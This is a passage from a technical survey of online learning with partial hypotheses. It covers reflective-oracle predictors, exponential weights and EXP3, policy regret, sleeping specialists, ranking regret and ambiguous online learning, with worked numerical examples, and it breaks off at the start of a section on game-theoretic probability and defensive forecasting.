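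This argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction. The class contains only hypotheses that a program can approximate from below, but $M$'s forecasts are only limit computable, which is a weaker property, so a rival built from them might not belong to the class.

Kusum, in a fellowship project posted on arXiv, repairs the argument with a reflective oracle, one of the constructions that solve versions of the grain-of-truth problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program cannot settle by itself. Here the programs can flip coins, and each question is whether a program $T$ outputs 1 after a history $\sigma$ with probability greater than a threshold $p$. $T$ may use the same oracle.

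Such questions could create a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that value neither answer is an error.

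An oracle is reflective if, for every program $T$ and history $\sigma$, there is a value $q$ such that the oracle answers yes whenever $p < q$ and no whenever $p > q$. It may randomize only when $p = q$. If $T$ always halts, $q$ is the probability that it outputs 1. If $T$ sometimes runs forever, $q$ also determines how to divide the missing probability between 0 and 1. Every program therefore defines a proper probability measure, which assigns no probability to the sequence ending.

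The class of all these measures contains a predictor $\xi$ with $\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(x)$ for every member $\nu$ and every string $x$. Programs with access to the oracle can compute $\xi$'s forecasts to any precision, so hypotheses that use those forecasts also belong to the class. Ordinary Solomonoff induction lacks this property.

Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for the copying rule. The rival has the same loss as $\xi$ on first bits and no loss on copies. On every sequence that obeys the rule, the total log loss of $\xi$ on the copies is therefore at most $(K + C)\ln 2$, where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the rule. For $K = 100$, ignoring $C$, this bound is 69.3. Each forecast below 0.9 for a correct copy adds more than $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ to the loss, so an infinite sequence can contain at most 657 such forecasts.

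### Rules that specify a range of probabilities

Kusum's main theorem covers rules that restrict the probability of the next bit without fixing it. After each history, the model gives a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the probability of a 1, and a program must be able to compute both. Where the model does not restrict the probability, the bounds are 0 and 1. Such bounds define an incomplete model in Kosoy's sense.

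The comparison hypothesis moves each forecast of $\xi$ to the nearest point in the permitted interval. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, it replaces a forecast of 0.5 with 0.4 and leaves a forecast of 0.3 alone. When $\xi$ is outside the interval, the comparison hypothesis has the lower expected loss, wherever in the interval the true probability lies. In the example its advantage is smallest when the true probability is 0.4:

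$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} \approx 0.0201.$$

In general, the advantage is at least twice the squared distance $d_t$ between the forecast at step $t$ and the interval, which is 0.02 here. The total expected advantage cannot exceed $(K + C)\ln 2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\right] \le \frac{(K + C)\ln 2}{2},$$

where $K$ is now the length of the shortest program that computes both bounds. The expectation can be under any measure that satisfies the model, including one that describes an adversary who sees every forecast before choosing the next bit's probability.

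For a model with $K = 100$ bits, and ignoring $C$, the expected sum is at most 34.7. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such errors over an infinite sequence is at most about 3,470. The bound does not restrict when they occur, and $C$ depends on the choice of programming language and could be large. Still, the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the rule, however complex the unmodelled part is.

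Kusum extends the theorem to events that depend on the next $m$ bits, such as "at least three of the next ten bits will be ones". The bound on the expected sum of squared errors becomes $m(K + \lceil\log_2 m\rceil + C)\ln 2/2$, where $K$ includes the description of the events. For ten bits and $K = 100$, again ignoring $C$, the bound is about 360. Longer forecasts are therefore also learnable, but the bound grows slightly faster than in proportion to $m$. Kosoy's theorem covers a wider range of models, as well as forecasts of the whole future, but doesn't give a rate.

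### Calibration on every sequence

The two-hypothesis mixture is also badly calibrated, because it assigns probability 2/3 to copies that are correct every time. Kusum shows that the reflective predictor cannot keep making this kind of error on any sequence, even one that follows no useful rule.

The comparison hypothesis in this proof adjusts $\xi$'s forecasts when they fall within a chosen range. Suppose $\xi$ repeatedly forecasts 0.7, but only 60 per cent of the corresponding bits are ones. The comparison hypothesis could forecast 0.595 on those rounds and copy $\xi$ on all others. Its log loss would then be lower than $\xi$'s by an average of about 0.0225 per adjusted round. If its total advantage were limited to 69.3, as for a 100-bit rule, $\xi$ could make this error for only about 3,100 rounds.

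The formal result applies to forecasts within a window, such as 0.65 to 0.75, and gives less weight to those near the edges. If the total weight of the forecasts in the window grows without limit, the weighted average of the outcomes and the weighted average of the forecasts become arbitrarily close. The weights must vary continuously with the forecast because the rival computes its adjustments from approximations of $\xi$'s forecasts, and an approximation cannot guarantee which side of a sharp edge a forecast is on.

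### Open questions for the ordinary predictor

No ordinary program can compute the reflective predictor's forecasts. Kusum notes that a reflective oracle can be limit computable, which puts it out of practical reach in the same way as Solomonoff induction. A learner with a small, fixed class of complete models can still get stuck at 2/3.

Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the ordinary normalized Solomonoff predictor also learns rules that involve chance, such as "each copy is correct with probability 0.95". Kusum's theorem shows that the reflective predictor does, because such a rule is an interval of zero width, but Kusum states that this doesn't settle the question for the ordinary one. The rates that Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove are for rules without exceptions. Lattimore and colleagues also asked about rules whose program may run forever instead of reporting that it abstains. They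 suspect that their theorem fails for these rules, because the proof requires finding the first place where a program's output breaks the rule, and no general procedure can do this if the rule's own program may never finish.

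## Prediction with expert advice

No real computer can run the universal predictors of the previous section. Prediction with expert advice has a more modest goal. The learner has a list of $N$ rules for forecasting or deciding, called experts, and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them on whatever sequence arrives, without assuming that any of them is right. An expert can be a complete model, a person, or one of several copies of a program with different settings.

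### From halving to weighted votes

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, start from the halving algorithm, an older method for yes-or-no questions. The learner follows the majority vote of the experts that have made no mistakes so far, a method that Bauwens and Kuznetsov adapt to labelling rules. If one of 16 experts is always right, the learner makes at most four mistakes. The method is unreliable when no expert is perfect, because a single mislabelled example can permanently remove the best one.

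Littlestone and Warmuth instead keep a mistaken expert but multiply its weight by a fixed factor, such as 1/2. The learner follows the side with the larger total weight. If the best expert makes $m$ mistakes, the learner makes at most a constant times $m + \log N$. No deterministic learner can bring this constant below 2 in general, because an adversary can anticipate its choices. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore also give a randomized version, which follows an expert picked with probability proportional to its weight. With a suitable factor, its long-run error rate comes as close as one likes to the best expert's.

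Vladimir Vovk published a related method in 1990. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (1997) extended the approach to any decision whose loss has a known range. Freund and Schapire describe a gambler who keeps losing on horses and lets his friends bet for him. He divides a fixed stake among them before each race, and wants to win nearly as much as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend.

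### Exponential weights

Freund and Schapire call their algorithm Hedge, though it is now usually called exponential weights. On round $t$, expert $i$ has a loss $\ell_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1. The learner chooses a learning rate $\eta > 0$ in advance and proceeds as follows.

1. Give every expert a weight of $1/N$.
2. On each round, pick an expert at random and follow its advice. The probability $p_{t,i}$ of picking expert $i$ is its share of the total weight.
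3. Observe the losses of all the experts.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}$, and return to step 2.

The proof of the regret bound tracks the total weight. Let $W_t$ be the total before round $t$, so that $W_1 = 1$. Let $L_i$ be the total loss of expert $i$ after $T$ rounds, and $L$ the learner's total expected loss. The final total is at least as large as the weight of any one expert:

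$$W_{T+1} \ge \frac1N e^{-\eta L_i}.$$

The total also has an upper limit, because it shrinks whenever the learner does badly. On round $t$ it shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}} \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-\eta\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i} + \frac{\eta^2}{8}\Big).$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) derives it in full from the fact that a quantity between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, which is where the term $\eta^2/8$ comes from. Multiplying the factors for all rounds gives $W_{T+1} \le \exp(-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8)$. Combining this with the lower limit, taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

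$$L - L_i \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large because the learner is slow to abandon bad experts, and a large $\eta$ makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The best choice is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$.

For 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 118 extra losses. If the best expert errs on 40 per cent of rounds, the learner can expect to err on at most about 41.2 per cent. The learning rate is 0.047, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by less than 5 per cent, but an expert with 100 more mistakes than another has less than 1 per cent of the other's weight. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, rising only to 288 for 16 million.

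Freund and Schapire's own bound for the same example is looser, at about 238, but it improves when some expert is good. If the learner knows in advance that the best expert will lose at most 100, the extra loss is at most about 26. They also point out that, for losses in general, no algorithm can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor.

The result for log loss is much stronger. With $\eta = 1$, the factor $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability that an expert gave to the outcome, so step 4 becomes Bayes' rule. A learner that forecasts with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, instead of picking one expert at random, is a Bayesian mixture with equal initial weights. Its regret is at most $\ln N$ for a sequence of any length. For 16 experts, this bound is about 2.77.

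### Experts that are good at different things

Like the guarantee for Bayesian mixtures, these bounds are only relative to the best single expert, which may be poor. Suppose that each round brings one of 16 kinds of question, chosen at random. Each expert always answers one kind correctly, a different kind for each expert, and flips a coin on the rest. Every expert then errs on about 46.9 per cent of rounds. A learner that follows expert $i$ with probability $p_i$ has an expected error rate of

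$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} \frac{1}{16}\times\frac{1-p_i}{2} = \frac{15}{32},$$

which is again 46.9 per cent, whatever the probabilities are, unless the learner lets them depend on the kind of question. Its expected loss equals that of every expert, so the guarantee has nothing to complain of. Yet someone who knew whom to ask would never make a mistake.

An expert on the copying rule also has to guess the first bits, so if those are unpredictable, it gets a quarter of all bits wrong.

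Littlestone and Warmuth say that the learner needs a pool with at least one good member. One could create such a member by adding an expert for every way of assigning the 16 kinds of question to the 16 original experts, which makes about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ experts. The regret bound rises only to about 471 over 10,000 rounds, so the learner would err on fewer than 5 per cent of them. But the algorithm has to update a weight for every expert, which is infeasible with so many. In this example, one can instead run a separate copy of the algorithm for each kind of question. This requires kinds that are known in advance and don't overlap, and experts that abstain may not divide the rounds into such kinds.

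Littlestone and Warmuth also give a variant in which no weight falls below a threshold, so an expert that was bad for a long time can recover quickly. If the sequence splits into $s$ segments with a different best expert in each, the number of mistakes is at most a constant times $s \log N$ plus the mistakes of those experts in their own segments. This bound is useful when there are a few long segments. In the example, the right expert changes on almost every round, so $s$ is nearly as large as $T$ and the bound is useless.

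### Seeing only one reward

Exponential weights requires every expert's loss, but a bird that pulls one lever sees only the seeds from that lever. Researchers call a problem with this limited feedback a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer et al., 2002) introduced EXP3, the standard algorithm for bandit problems with arbitrary losses.

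EXP3 runs exponential weights on estimated losses. If the learner chose an action with probability $p$ and saw a loss of $\ell$, the estimate for that action is $\ell/p$, and the estimate for every other action is 0. Consider an action with a loss of 0.6 that the learner picks one time in ten. Its estimate is 6 when the learner picks it and 0 otherwise, so on average the estimate is 0.6, as it should be. (The original version also reserves a little probability for picking an action uniformly at random.)

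The estimates are right on average but have high variance, which weakens the regret bound. The proof by total weight still works, except that the average squared estimate can now be as large as the number of actions $k$. For the basic version, this replaces the term $\eta T/8$ in the bound with $\eta k T/2$, and the best choice of $\eta$ gives an expected regret of at most $\sqrt{2kT\ln k}$. With 16 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 942, eight times the bound for a learner that sees the result of every action. With 16 million actions, the bound would be far larger than the number of rounds and so would guarantee nothing.

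A better algorithm can remove the logarithm but not the dependence on $k$. According to *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{kT}$, much as with random rewards, although those also allow faster rates in favourable cases. Theorists handle infinitely many actions by assuming that the rewards have some structure. In adversarial linear bandits, for example, the reward must be a linear function of the action on every round, but the adversary can change the function between rounds. Appel and Kosoy object that this still requires the environment to have a simple, unambiguous description within each round.

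### Environments that react

The proof for exponential weights does not require the losses to be fixed in advance. Freund and Schapire allow the adversary to choose them after seeing the learner's current probabilities. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) shows more generally that if a learner uses fresh randomness on each round and has sublinear regret against oblivious adversaries, it also has sublinear regret against adaptive ones with high probability. The bound still holds against an adaptive adversary, but ordinary regret no longer has its simple meaning.

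Let $f_t(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$ be the loss on round $t$ after the actions $x_1, \ldots, x_t$. If the learner plays $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, its ordinary regret relative to a fixed action $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_{t-1},y)\Big].$$

The second term describes an impossible history, in which the adversary responds to the learner's real actions but the learner plays $y$ on every round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari observe in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that a learner can exploit this. Suppose some action always makes the adversary give every action a loss of 1 on the next round. A learner that repeats this action incurs a loss of 1 on every round after the first, but so does every alternative in the formula, so the learner's regret stops growing.

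They propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner with what would have happened if it had played $y$ from the start:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)\Big] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(y,\ldots,y).$$

No learner can keep this regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. In the proof, $y$ is an action that the learner plays first with some probability $p > 0$. The adversary gives a loss of 1 on every later round if the first action was $y$, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is then about $pT$, while always playing any other action would have had zero loss. Ordinary regret is zero here because the action in each round never affects that round's loss. This adversary sets a trap, like the one in Gelb's example of heaven and hell.

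A less contrived adversary defeats EXP3 in particular. It simulates the algorithm and sets each action's loss to EXP3's current probability of choosing that action. EXP3 drifts towards choosing uniformly and loses about $1/k$ on each round, whereas repeating any single action from the start would have led to a sublinear total loss.

Learning becomes possible if the adversary has bounded memory, so that each loss depends only on the current action and the previous $m$ actions. A penalty for switching actions is an example with $m = 1$. Arora, Dekel and Tewari divide time into batches, repeat one action throughout each batch, and report only the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the losses are those the action would have incurred if the learner had always played it. Longer batches waste a smaller share of rounds but leave fewer batches to learn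 from, and the best batch length for EXP3 gives a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. For two actions, $m = 1$ and a million rounds, their bound is about 43,000 with batches of 47 rounds, compared with about 3,100 for the ordinary regret bound they quote for EXP3.

The choice of benchmark can change which behaviour counts as good. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, consider a version in which mutual defection gives each player 0.2 per round. Two players who both keep their ordinary regret sublinear end up at mutual defection on average. If both play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, each gets 0.6 per round. Tit-for-tat's ordinary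 regret grows in proportion to time, because defecting against the same sequence of cooperative moves would have given a higher payoff.

Liu and colleagues propose a benchmark in which both the alternative strategy and the opponents can respond to the history. They prove that sublinear regret then requires the alternative to change slowly over time and both sides to have imperfect recall. Even a memory of one round can be too much, because players can encode older events in their current actions and read them back on the next round. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of the past fades exponentially.

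Stronger assumptions about the opponent also allow faster learning. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, with a matching lower bound, against opponents with bounded memory. The paper assumes that the opponent responds by a fixed rule to the learner's recent policies, and that small changes in those policies produce small changes in the response. The learner keeps the same policy until the data refute the model used to choose it.

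Daniela Pucci de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo raised the problem of reactive environments years before the work on policy regret, first in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. Standard algorithms match the best expert on a fixed sequence of states, but they note that this may be the wrong comparison in a repeated game where the other player responds. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004) replaces regret with a definition of the value that a learner can discover for each expert, and gives a method that does as well as the best expert in the long run. Traps violate an assumption that Arora, Dekel and Tewari identify behind this work, that the learner can estimate an action's true value at any point in the game by repeating it for long enough.

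Another response is to exclude the effects of the learner's past actions from its comparison with the experts. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* gives an example in which each expert would suffer no loss if the learner had stuck with that expert's initial action. A learner that started with action 0 cannot tell from this how well expert 1 would do now. The paper compares the learner with what an expert could achieve if it took over in the learner's actual situation.

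Even-dar, Kakade and Mansour (2004), in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process*, consider a partly reactive environment, where an adversary can change the rewards but the rules for moving between states stay fixed. They bound their algorithms' regret relative to the best stationary policy, and the bounds do not depend on the number of states. If the adversary can also choose the transitions, it can be impossible to keep regret low relative to the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of such problems in which this regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

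### What partial hypotheses are meant to change

An expert's losses count on every round, including rounds it has no information about, whereas a partial hypothesis's losses need not. When several partial hypotheses are true, the learner aims to use all of them, but methods for expert advice guarantee only that it matches the best expert overall. A partial hypothesis can also be inexact. For example, it could be that the reward in a bandit problem stays within a set of possibilities around a linear function, without necessarily being linear.

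Partial hypotheses also offer a benchmark that doesn't depend on how the environment would have treated a different learner. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the maximin value, the best expected reward that a policy can guarantee against every environment the hypothesis allows. If one action gives a reward of at least 0.6 on average after any history, and no policy can guarantee more, the benchmark is 0.6 per round. Using this benchmark also avoids the exponential lower bound for comparisons with the best action in hindsight.

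The learner is still limited by seeing only one reward per round, and a hostile environment can still harm it. Against the adversary that punishes one first action forever, no action guarantees a reward after every history, so the maximin benchmark is zero and a learner that loses every round has no regret. Similarly, a hypothesis that does not constrain the other player's moves in the prisoner's dilemma guarantees only the 0.2 from defecting. To aim for 0.6, the learner needs a hypothesis about how the other player responds, and it must evaluate plans that last several rounds. Appel and Kosoy's framework allows this because one "action" can be a policy for a whole episode.

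## Specialists that predict only on some rounds

An expert on the copying rule has no prediction for the first bit of each pair, and the simplest remedy is to let it abstain there. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) calls an expert that may abstain a specialist. It is awake on the rounds when it predicts and asleep on the others. The paper's example is a program that sorts news articles into categories such as politics, weather and sports. Each word in the vocabulary can have its own specialist, which is awake only when the word appears in the article. There may be 100,000 specialists, but only a few are awake for any one article.

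The learner observes which specialists are awake before it makes its forecast. An adversary may choose the awake set, the specialists' predictions and the outcome.

### Combining the specialists that are awake

For log loss, Freund and colleagues adapt Bayesian mixing as follows.

1. Give each specialist an initial weight, with the weights summing to 1.
2. On each round, forecast with the weighted average of the awake specialists' forecasts.
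3. Observe the outcome, and multiply the weight of each awake specialist by the probability it gave to that outcome.
4. Rescale the awake specialists' weights so that their total is the same as before the round. Leave the other weights alone.

Without step 4, specialists would lose weight relative to the sleeping ones just for being awake, since step 3 multiplies their weights by numbers below 1. The rescaling amounts to dividing by the probability that the combined forecast gave to the outcome. The logarithm of an awake specialist's weight therefore rises by exactly the learner's loss minus the specialist's loss. Adding up these changes, and using the fact that no weight can exceed 1, gives

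$$\sum_{t\,:\,i\text{ awake}} \big(\hat\ell_t - \ell_{t,i}\big) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_i},$$

where $\hat\ell_t$ is the learner's loss on round $t$, $\ell_{t,i}$ is the loss of specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is its initial weight. The left side is the learner's regret relative to specialist $i$, which counts only the rounds when $i$ was awake. For 16 specialists with equal weights, it is at most 2.77 for every one of them, on any sequence.

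Equivalently, the algorithm treats a sleeping specialist as if it had made the combined forecast. *MetaCURL* (2024) uses this idea to turn any method for ordinary experts into one for specialists. The learner averages the forecasts of the awake specialists, assigns the result to every sleeping one, and treats them all as ordinary experts. When a specialist is asleep, its loss equals the learner's, so the round adds nothing to the learner's regret against it. Kusum's proof for the reflective predictor fills the gaps in a rule in much the same way, but here the learner needs no oracle because it can compute the combined forecast from the awake specialists alone.

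The conversion preserves the original method's regret bound, which may be too weak for a specialist that is rarely awake. For example, exponential weights has a bound of 118 extra losses over 10,000 rounds. This guarantees nothing for a specialist awake on only 100 of those rounds, since the learner cannot lose more than 100 on them. The log-loss bound does not have this problem because it does not grow with time. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) obtains a bound that also depends on $\ln(1/w_i)$ for a wider class of losses. Its method, defensive forecasting, reduces to Bayes' rule when the loss is log loss.

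### The copied-bit sequence

Suppose the learner has one specialist for the copying rule, which is awake only on second bits and gives probability 1 to a correct copy. It also has a default expert that is always awake and treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Each starts with a weight of 1/2.

On first bits only the default is awake, so the forecast is 1/2 and the weights do not change, whatever the bit turns out to be. On second bits both are awake. The specialist gives the correct copy twice the probability that the default does, so each copy doubles the odds in the specialist's favour. After 10 copied bits the odds are 1024 to 1, and the forecast for the next copy is

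$$\frac{1024}{1025}\times 1 + \frac{1}{1025}\times\frac12 \approx 0.9995.$$

The learner's total loss on the copies is at most $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), no matter how long the sequence is or how an adversary picks the first bits.

The same change fixes the mixture that stayed at 2/3 on a sequence of ones. If the copying model abstains on first bits, the forecast for a copy again reaches 0.9995 after ten pairs. The learner also keeps the constant model's perfect forecasts of the first bits, so it does better than either model alone.

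A specialist that is certain of the rule loses all its weight at the first wrong copy. If it gives correct copies a probability of 0.99 instead, the odds in its favor after ten of them are about 926 to 1. A wrong copy then cuts the odds to about 19 to 1, and six more correct ones restore them.

### A few specialists in place of many experts

The previous section described 16 experts, each of which predicts correctly on one of 16 kinds of question. The learner needed $16^{16}$ combined experts to compete with the best assignment of experts to kinds. With specialists, 256 are enough, one for each pairing of an expert with a kind. Freund and colleagues prove a more general bound that compares the learner with a mixture of specialists. For log loss, it limits the learner's extra loss over the best assignment to $16\ln 16$, about 44, the same as the bound for a Bayesian mixture of all $16^{16}$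 combinations.

Different specialists can be awake on the same round, whereas the kinds of question in that example don't overlap. When predicting bits, for example, one specialist might be awake whenever the last bit was 1 and another whenever the last two bits were 01. Freund and colleagues use overlapping specialists to predict nearly as well as the best simplified version of a decision graph, a flowchart of tests that ends in a forecast. They assign one specialist to each edge of the graph. If the full graph has 1,000 edges and the best simplified version ends in 10 of them, the extra log loss compared with that version is at most $10\ln 100$, or about 46, even though the number of simplified versions can be exponential in the size of the graph.

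Specialists can also handle a best expert that changes over time. For every expert and every interval of rounds, the learner creates a specialist that is awake only during that interval. There are infinitely many specialists, but Freund and colleagues show how to update them using one weight per original expert. If there are $k$ segments in $T$ rounds, their bound on the extra loss is roughly $k\ln T$ larger than the bound for a mixture that knows $k$ and $T$ in advance.

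*Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) rewrites regret against a changing sequence of experts as regret against specialists, provided that the best expert is always awake. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) builds on a reduction by Tosh and Hsu, who used specialists to learn predictors that are accurate within each of several groups. With $n$ examples, the excess error of their reduction shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

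### What a specialist cannot express

Kosoy compares specialists with incomplete models for forecasting the next observation when there are finitely many possible observations. In this setting, incomplete models that fix the distribution of the observation on chosen rounds and leave the other rounds free are a special case of specialists. The copying rule is one such model. This correspondence no longer holds for longer forecasts, because a specialist for the copying rule predicts only the next copy, whereas the incomplete model also constrains every later one.

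Even for the next observation, a specialist must either give a full forecast or abstain. If the symbols are 0 to 3, the model "the next symbol is odd" does neither, because it applies on every round but doesn't specify how the probability is split between 1 and 3.

Choosing a split causes the same failure as plain mixing. Suppose a specialist gives 1 and 3 a probability of 1/2 each, and its rival gives 0.7 to 3 and 0.1 to each of the other symbols. If every symbol is a 3, the specialist loses weight on every round, even though its claim that symbols are odd is always true. The combined forecast approaches the rival's, which always gives even symbols a total probability of 0.2.

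Kosoy's noisy-sensor model, which requires each of three readings to have probability at least 0.1 but leaves the exact probabilities open, causes the same difficulty. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A specialist that chooses equal probabilities has an average loss of 1.10 per round. A rival that forecasts 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 violates the 0.1 minimum, but its average loss is only 0.68, so the learner ends up following the rival.

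One possible fix extends the idea that a sleeping specialist agrees with the combined forecast. The hypothesis "odd" could give no probability to 0 and 2, and divide its probability between 1 and 3 in the same ratio as the combined forecast does. In the example, it would then give 3 a probability of 0.875, compared with the rival's 0.7. If the two hypotheses started with equal weights, the combined probability of an even symbol would fall from 0.1 to about 0.002 after 20 rounds. With several hypotheses about different features, however, each one's forecast depends on the combined forecast, which depends on all of them. The learner then has to solve for a self-consistent forecast instead of just averaging.

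### When actions are unavailable

A related problem arises when the available actions change from round to round, as when a network route is down or a shop has sold out of a product. Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma (2010), in *Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits*, argue that the natural benchmark is then a ranking of all the actions. Someone who knew the average payoff of every action would rank them by it and always take the highest-ranked one available. Ranking regret is the payoff from following the best fixed ranking minus the learner's payoff.

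This benchmark can be more demanding than regret against each action separately. Suppose that on half the rounds only A and B are available, with payoffs of 0.6 and 0. On the other half only B and C are available, with payoffs of 1 and 0.6. A learner that picks A when it is available and C otherwise averages 0.6. It has no regret against A or C on the rounds when they are available, and it does better than B, which averages 0.5. But the ranking A, B, C averages 0.8, because it uses B only when A is missing.

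When each action's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Kleinberg and colleagues use an efficient method that chooses the available action with the best average payoff so far. They show that its ranking regret stays below a constant that depends on the gaps between the actions' average payoffs, even when an adversary controls which actions are available.

When an adversary also controls the payoffs, the learner can treat every ranking as an expert and run exponential weights. For 16 actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 392. This approach is computationally difficult because 16 actions have about $2 \times 10^{13}$ rankings.

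*Learning Hurdles for Sleeping Experts* (Kanade and Steinke, 2012) gives evidence that no efficient method exists by showing that such a method could be used to learn rules such as "a patient is ill if they have a fever or are unvaccinated". Each yes-or-no feature has two actions, one available when the feature is present and the other when it is absent. These actions give a reward of 1 if the patient is ill. Another action, "healthy", is always available and gives a reward of 1 if the patient is well. A ranking that places "fever present" and "vaccination absent" above "healthy", and every other action below it, makes the same predictions as the rule.

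An efficient algorithm with low ranking regret would therefore do nearly as well as the best rule of this form, even on data that no such rule fits perfectly. Earlier results show that such an algorithm could be used to efficiently learn any reasonably short formula made of "ands" joined by "ors". How to do this had been an open problem for over 25 years when Kanade and Steinke wrote their paper.

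The problem is hard because the adversary can coordinate availability with payoffs. *Sleeping Experts and Bandits with Stochastic Action Availability and Adversarial Rewards* gives an efficient algorithm for random availability, with regret of order $\sqrt{T\log n}$ for $n$ actions. Kanade and Steinke note that their hardness result does not apply to the notion of regret used by Freund and colleagues, for which efficient algorithms exist. *Online Learning with Primary and Secondary Losses* (2020) uses that notion instead of ranking regret for this reason.

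### Predicting a set of labels

In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy studies hypotheses that are partial about the outcome. On each round the learner sees an instance $x$, such as the motion of a car so far, and predicts a label $y$, such as where the car will be next. A hypothesis $h$ assigns to each instance a set $h(x)$ of permitted labels, and the learner also predicts a set, $\alpha$. If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

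$$y \in \alpha \subseteq h^*(x).$$

A learner makes an overconfidence mistake if it leaves out the observed label, and an underconfidence mistake if it includes a label that the true hypothesis forbids, such as a position the car could not reach. Counting underconfidence mistakes stops the learner from succeeding by always predicting every label. Kosoy does not require $\alpha$ to equal $h^*(x)$, because an adversary could prevent the learner from ever seeing some permitted labels.

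The learner cannot always tell when it has been underconfident, which slows learning. In one example, each of 16 hypotheses requires the label 1 on one particular instance and permits either label everywhere else. This class can force 15 mistakes, whereas the halving algorithm makes at most four with 16 ordinary hypotheses.

An infinite version of this class explains the new rate. When the learner repeatedly sees an instance with the label 1, it doesn't know whether 0 is forbidden there. It may be underconfident every time if it keeps predicting both labels, but once it predicts only 1, the adversary can produce a 0. A reasonable compromise over $N$ rounds is to predict both labels until an instance has appeared $\sqrt N$ times without a 0, and only 1 after that. The one restricted instance then causes at most $\sqrt N$ mistakes. At most $\sqrt N$ other instances can appear that often, and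 each causes at most one mistake, because a single 0 shows that both labels are permitted. The total is at most $2\sqrt N$, or 200 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, and Kosoy proves that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

Her main theorem is that, for a finite set of labels, the smallest possible worst-case number of mistakes for each class either stays below a constant, grows like $\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors, or equals $N$. In ordinary online learning, only the first and last cases occur. For a finite class $\mathcal H$, one of her algorithms makes at most a constant times $\sqrt{N\log|\mathcal H|}$ mistakes, where the constant depends on the sets of labels that the hypotheses use. The algorithm discards any hypothesis that rules out an observed label. Among the rest, it gives more weight to those under which its past predictions would have been underconfident, which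 increases the influence of hypotheses it has repeatedly ignored.

The same three rates occur in apple tasting, a problem where a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Kosoy shows that one can translate any apple-tasting problem into ambiguous online learning without changing the optimal number of mistakes. Wrongly leaving an apple untasted corresponds to an underconfidence mistake.

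Ambiguous online learning can express "the next symbol is odd", but not the noisy-sensor model, because its hypotheses contain no probabilities. It also assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class and never fails. Kosoy reports that classical methods do not seem to work without this assumption, and leaves open the case where each hypothesis predicts a set of probability distributions over labels.

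## Game-theoretic probability and defensive forecasting

A partial hypothesis can also be expressed as a betting strategy. Someone who knows the copying rule can bet on the second bit of each pair and stake nothing on the first. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk set out a theory of probability based on such bets in a 2001 book. In their theory, a probability is a price at which a forecaster offers to trade, and a forecaster fails if someone can get rich by trading at those prices.

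### The betting game

The game has three players: a forecaster, a gambler (whom Shafer and Vovk call Skeptic) and reality, which chooses the outcomes. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, gives a version in which each outcome is a bit. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, and each round has four steps.

1. Reality reveals some data $x_n$, such as the first bit of a pair.
2. The forecaster announces a price $p_n$ between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next bit $y_n$ is 1, and nothing otherwise.
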